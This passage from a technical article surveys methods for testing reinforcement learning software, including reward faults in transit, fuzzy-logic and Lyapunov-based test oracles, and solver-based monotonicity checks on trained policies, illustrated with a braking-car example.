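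It is also uncertain how closely the deliberate changes, or mutants, resemble real faults. Ahmed (2025) points out in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* that a mutant is a useful substitute only if tests that detect it also tend to detect the real fault. Ahmed says nobody had systematically examined this for deep learning before. Thomas and colleagues based their changes on real reports, which helps, but chose the size of each change themselves.

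### Rewards that change on the way to the learning program

If every reward arrives one step late and the braking car coasts into the obstacle, the agent receives −0.001 at the crash step instead of −100, and the episode ends before the penalty arrives. A test of the reward function would still pass, because the function computed the right number.

Gou and Lu planted up to 23 such faults in each of four simulated tasks. The faults delayed, zeroed, swapped or rounded rewards, observations and actions, or wrongly signalled the end of an episode. When a fault affected only some values, checking that the learning curve improved by a required minimum caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten sound runs caught at most 21%.

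In 723 of the 728 runs where the agent passed both checks, it scored no more than three standard deviations below the sound agents on an intact copy of the task. All the tasks gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold for sparse rewards or real robots.

A more reliable check records every step on both sides and compares the records. It detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs that used it, and typically added 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. It only compares what one side sent with what the other received, so it cannot detect a reward that the environment computed incorrectly.

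Training signals other than the reward can sometimes reveal a faulty reward function. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares healthy and faulty runs of reinforcement learning for language models. In a typical run with a reward fault, the reward rose while the optimisation behaved abnormally, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

### An oracle based on invented rewards

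If an agent behaves oddly although its reward has passed every test, the learning program may have a bug. But nobody knows exactly what agent a correct program should produce. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, avoid this problem by inventing rewards for which they know the desired behaviour:

1. Draw ten random "intended policies", each of which assigns a desired action to some reference states.
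2. For each policy, build a reward that increases as the agent's behaviour gets closer to it.
3. Train an agent with each reward and record how closely it follows the policy in every training round.
4. Fit a straight line to these scores. The run fails if the line slopes downwards, or if the scores settle and then stay clearly lower for five rounds in a row.
5. Report a bug if fewer than 70% of the runs pass.

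The closeness scores come from fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false. If the agent's state matches a reference state to a degree of 0.8 and its action matches the desired one to a degree of 0.5, the step scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues inserted 39 bugs into three algorithms from Stable-Baselines3, which gave 56 buggy versions across two tasks. For comparison, five people with different levels of experience judged the same programs by watching each agent before and after training and looking at its reward and loss curves.

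| Task | Judge | Buggy versions detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid without falling into holes) | Oracle | 9 of 36 | 0 of 3 | 31% |
| Frozen Lake | People | 23 of 36 | 1 of 3 | 64% |
| Mountain Car | Oracle | 10 of 20 | 0 of 2 | 55% |
| Mountain Car | People | 8 of 20 | 0 of 2 | 45% |

The paper's conclusion that the oracle is superior in complex tasks rests on a difference of two programs. Over both tasks, people detected 31 of the 56 buggy versions and the oracle detected 19. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because only five versions were bug-free, so calling every program buggy would have been right 92% of the time.

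One likely reason for the missed bugs is that the slope only has to be non-negative, so a program that learns very slowly or settles on a poor policy can still pass.

### An oracle based on Lyapunov stability

A year later, in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues used a stricter criterion based on Lyapunov functions from control theory. A Lyapunov function assigns every state of a system a number that works like energy. If a controller makes this number fall at every step, the system comes to rest.

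For example, suppose the state is a number $x$, the agent's action $u$ changes it to $x + u$, and the energy is $x^2$. At $x = 4$, the energy is 16. An action of −1 lowers it to 9, while +1 raises it to 25. An action of −10 overshoots zero, moving the state to −6 and raising the energy to 36.

The oracle uses systems with two state variables and two action variables:

1. Generate 20 random linear systems, each with a known stable controller and an energy function $V(X) = X^{T}PX$, where $X$ is the state and $P$ is a matrix calculated for that system.
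2. Train an agent on each system with the reward
$$r = e^{-V(X)} + \alpha e^{-\lVert X\rVert}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$
which is highest when the system is at rest.
3. Put each trained agent in 800 random states, let it act once, and count how often the energy falls.
4. Accept an agent if the energy falls in a large enough share of states, and accept the program if enough of the 20 agents pass.

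The experiment covered 112 versions of three algorithms, half of them buggy. Almost all the bugs were artificial, but three versions contained bugs from the library's history. In two of these, the program used the end-of-episode signal from the wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues tried 15 combinations of the two thresholds. Here are three of them and the results of three human judges:

| Judge | Share of states required | Share of agents required | Buggy versions detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
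|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 75% | 45 of 56 | 15 of 56 | 77% |
| Oracle | 97.5% | 75% | 36 of 56 | 2 of 56 | 80% |
| Oracle | 95% | 75% | 34 of 56 | 0 of 56 | 80% |
| People | – | – | 38 of 56 | 38 of 56 | 50% |

The thresholds in the top row appear best for finding bugs, but with them the oracle could not distinguish buggy from bug-free versions of TD3, one of the three algorithms. It flagged all 15 of each, which accounts for all its false alarms. The thresholds in the third row avoid this problem but miss 22 bugs. Zhang and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same programs they used to report the results, so the results might be worse on a new program.

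The bug-free versions were also made by adding harmless instructions to only three programs, so the 56 results provide much less evidence about false alarms on other correct programs than results from 56 different programs would.

The human judges had a difficult rule to work with. They saw six recordings for each program, and a single abnormal one was enough to label it buggy. If a judge wrongly marks 17% of normal recordings and the mistakes are independent, the rule flags

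$$1 - 0.83^6 \approx 67\%$$

of bug-free programs, close to the 68% that the judges flagged. A less strict rule might have made people look considerably better.

The oracle took at most 129 hours on a laptop for all 112 versions, or about 70 minutes each. Zhang and colleagues put its cost at \$7.87, compared with \$61.46 for the human judges.

Both oracles replace the designer's reward with their own, so they can't detect mistakes in the designer's reward. They do help narrow down the cause of bad behaviour. If the learning program passes, the cause may still be the reward, the environment or the training settings.

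### Monotonicity of a trained policy

The distance property has a counterpart for behaviour. At equal speed, a car nearer the obstacle should never brake more gently than one farther away. Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, check properties of this kind on trained neural networks whose actions are numbers. A policy $\pi$ is monotonically increasing in its $i$-th input if

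$$\pi(X) \le \pi(X + d\,e_i) \quad \text{for every input } X \text{ and every } d > 0,$$

where $e_i$ changes only that input. For braking as a function of distance, the inequality points the other way.

Two copies of the network are written as a set of equations and inequalities. Both receive the same input, except for one value that is shifted in the second copy. The solver Gurobi then searches for an input at which the two copies' actions are in the wrong order. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for every permitted input, including those that never came up in training.

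#### Results for a mobile network

Zangooei and colleagues applied this to an agent that allocates radio capacity to groups of users in a mobile network. The agent had 19 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 30 possible actions.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If other groups need less, this group never gets less | Fails |
| If this group's signal gets worse, it never gets less | Holds |
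| A tiny change in the inputs never changes the allocation much | Fails |

The counterexample for the first row was an important situation missing from the training data. For the last row, the solver found a case where changing the inputs by at most 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifted the allocation by 16 of 30 units. Random tests could easily miss such a narrow jump.

The method works only for small networks so far. A check took 0.87 seconds on a network with 15 actions and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but it took hours with larger layers. Zangooei and colleagues also wrote properties for a video-streaming agent but did not verify them.

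*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of single steps from checks of several consecutive steps. Monotonicity concerns single decisions, so it cannot show that a policy is safe; for example, a car that never brakes satisfies the braking property.

#### A monotone reward with a non-monotone best policy

If the braking car's reward is changed so that the braking penalty also applies in a crash, a crash earns $a - 100$ and any other step earns $a$, where $a$ is the negative deceleration. This reward satisfies the distance property, the speed property and the strict crash property. It also never gives gentler braking a lower score than harder braking that ends in the same state.

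Now let the car drive at speed 8, without discounting, and assume that it stays put once it has stopped:

| Position | What is possible | Best braking for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car can stop in several steps | 5 |
| 6 | Only full braking avoids a crash | 10 |
| 9 | A crash is unavoidable | 0.001 |

At position 9, full braking earns −110 and coasting −100.001, so the best policy is to coast. The agent then hits the obstacle at a speed of about 8, whereas full braking would have reduced this to 6.6. The policy violates the braking property even though the agent has correctly learned to maximize the reward. A penalty that rises steeply enough with impact speed would fix this.

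*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives four conditions that together guarantee a monotone best policy when states can be ranked on a single scale. In terms of rewards, they are:

- A better state never earns less for the same action.
- A better state makes better states more likely in the next step.
- The immediate advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as the state improves.
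- The effect of a higher action on the chance of reaching better states never shrinks either.

The distance property corresponds to the first condition only. In the example, the third condition fails when gentler braking is treated as the higher action. For a step that starts at position 9, coasting earns about 10 points more than full braking. From position 6 it earns 90 points less, because only the coasting car crashes, and from position 0 it earns 10 points more.

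The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) calls the last two restrictive and replaces them with others. Even when a monotone best policy exists, a trained network may not match it.

A developer could build monotonicity into the network instead. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) considers this for agents that order stock, but warns that the necessary constraints limit what the network can represent or make it hard to train. In the braking example, these constraints would also hide the fault in the reward.

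### Cost and reach of the checks

| Check | What it needs | Reported cost | Faults it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests of the reward | Properties and a generator | 43 seconds for all the braking car's mutants | Wrong rankings in the reward code |
| Records on both sides during training | Access to the environment and the learning program | About 3% more training time | Values that change in between |
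| Fuzzy-logic oracle | Ten training runs with invented rewards | Not reported | Bugs in the learning program |
| Lyapunov oracle | Twenty training runs with invented rewards | About 70 minutes per program | Bugs in the learning program |
| Test drives with trained agents | A trained agent, difficult starts and a measure of success | At least one full training run | Any fault that causes failures on those starts |
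| Verification of the policy | A small trained network and a property | Under a second to hours, after training | Wrong decisions, whatever their cause |

Checks after training cover more kinds of fault but reveal less about the cause. If a trained car crashes, the cause could be its reward, discount factor, learning program or training time. A failed distance test identifies two specific states and their rewards, so the developer knows where to look.

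There is little evidence on how well failures in the early checks predict failures after training. CriticHack's predictions about robot rewards are the most direct evidence among the studies described so far, but they did not involve comparisons like the distance property.

In a small experiment, a researcher could train ten agents with each of the six faulty braking rewards from the second section, as Thomas and colleagues did for their changes, and compare the crash rates with the test results. The distance test would probably be a poor predictor for two of the rewards, because it passes both the reward without a crash penalty, which should lead to many crashes, and the reward for harsh braking, which should lead to few.
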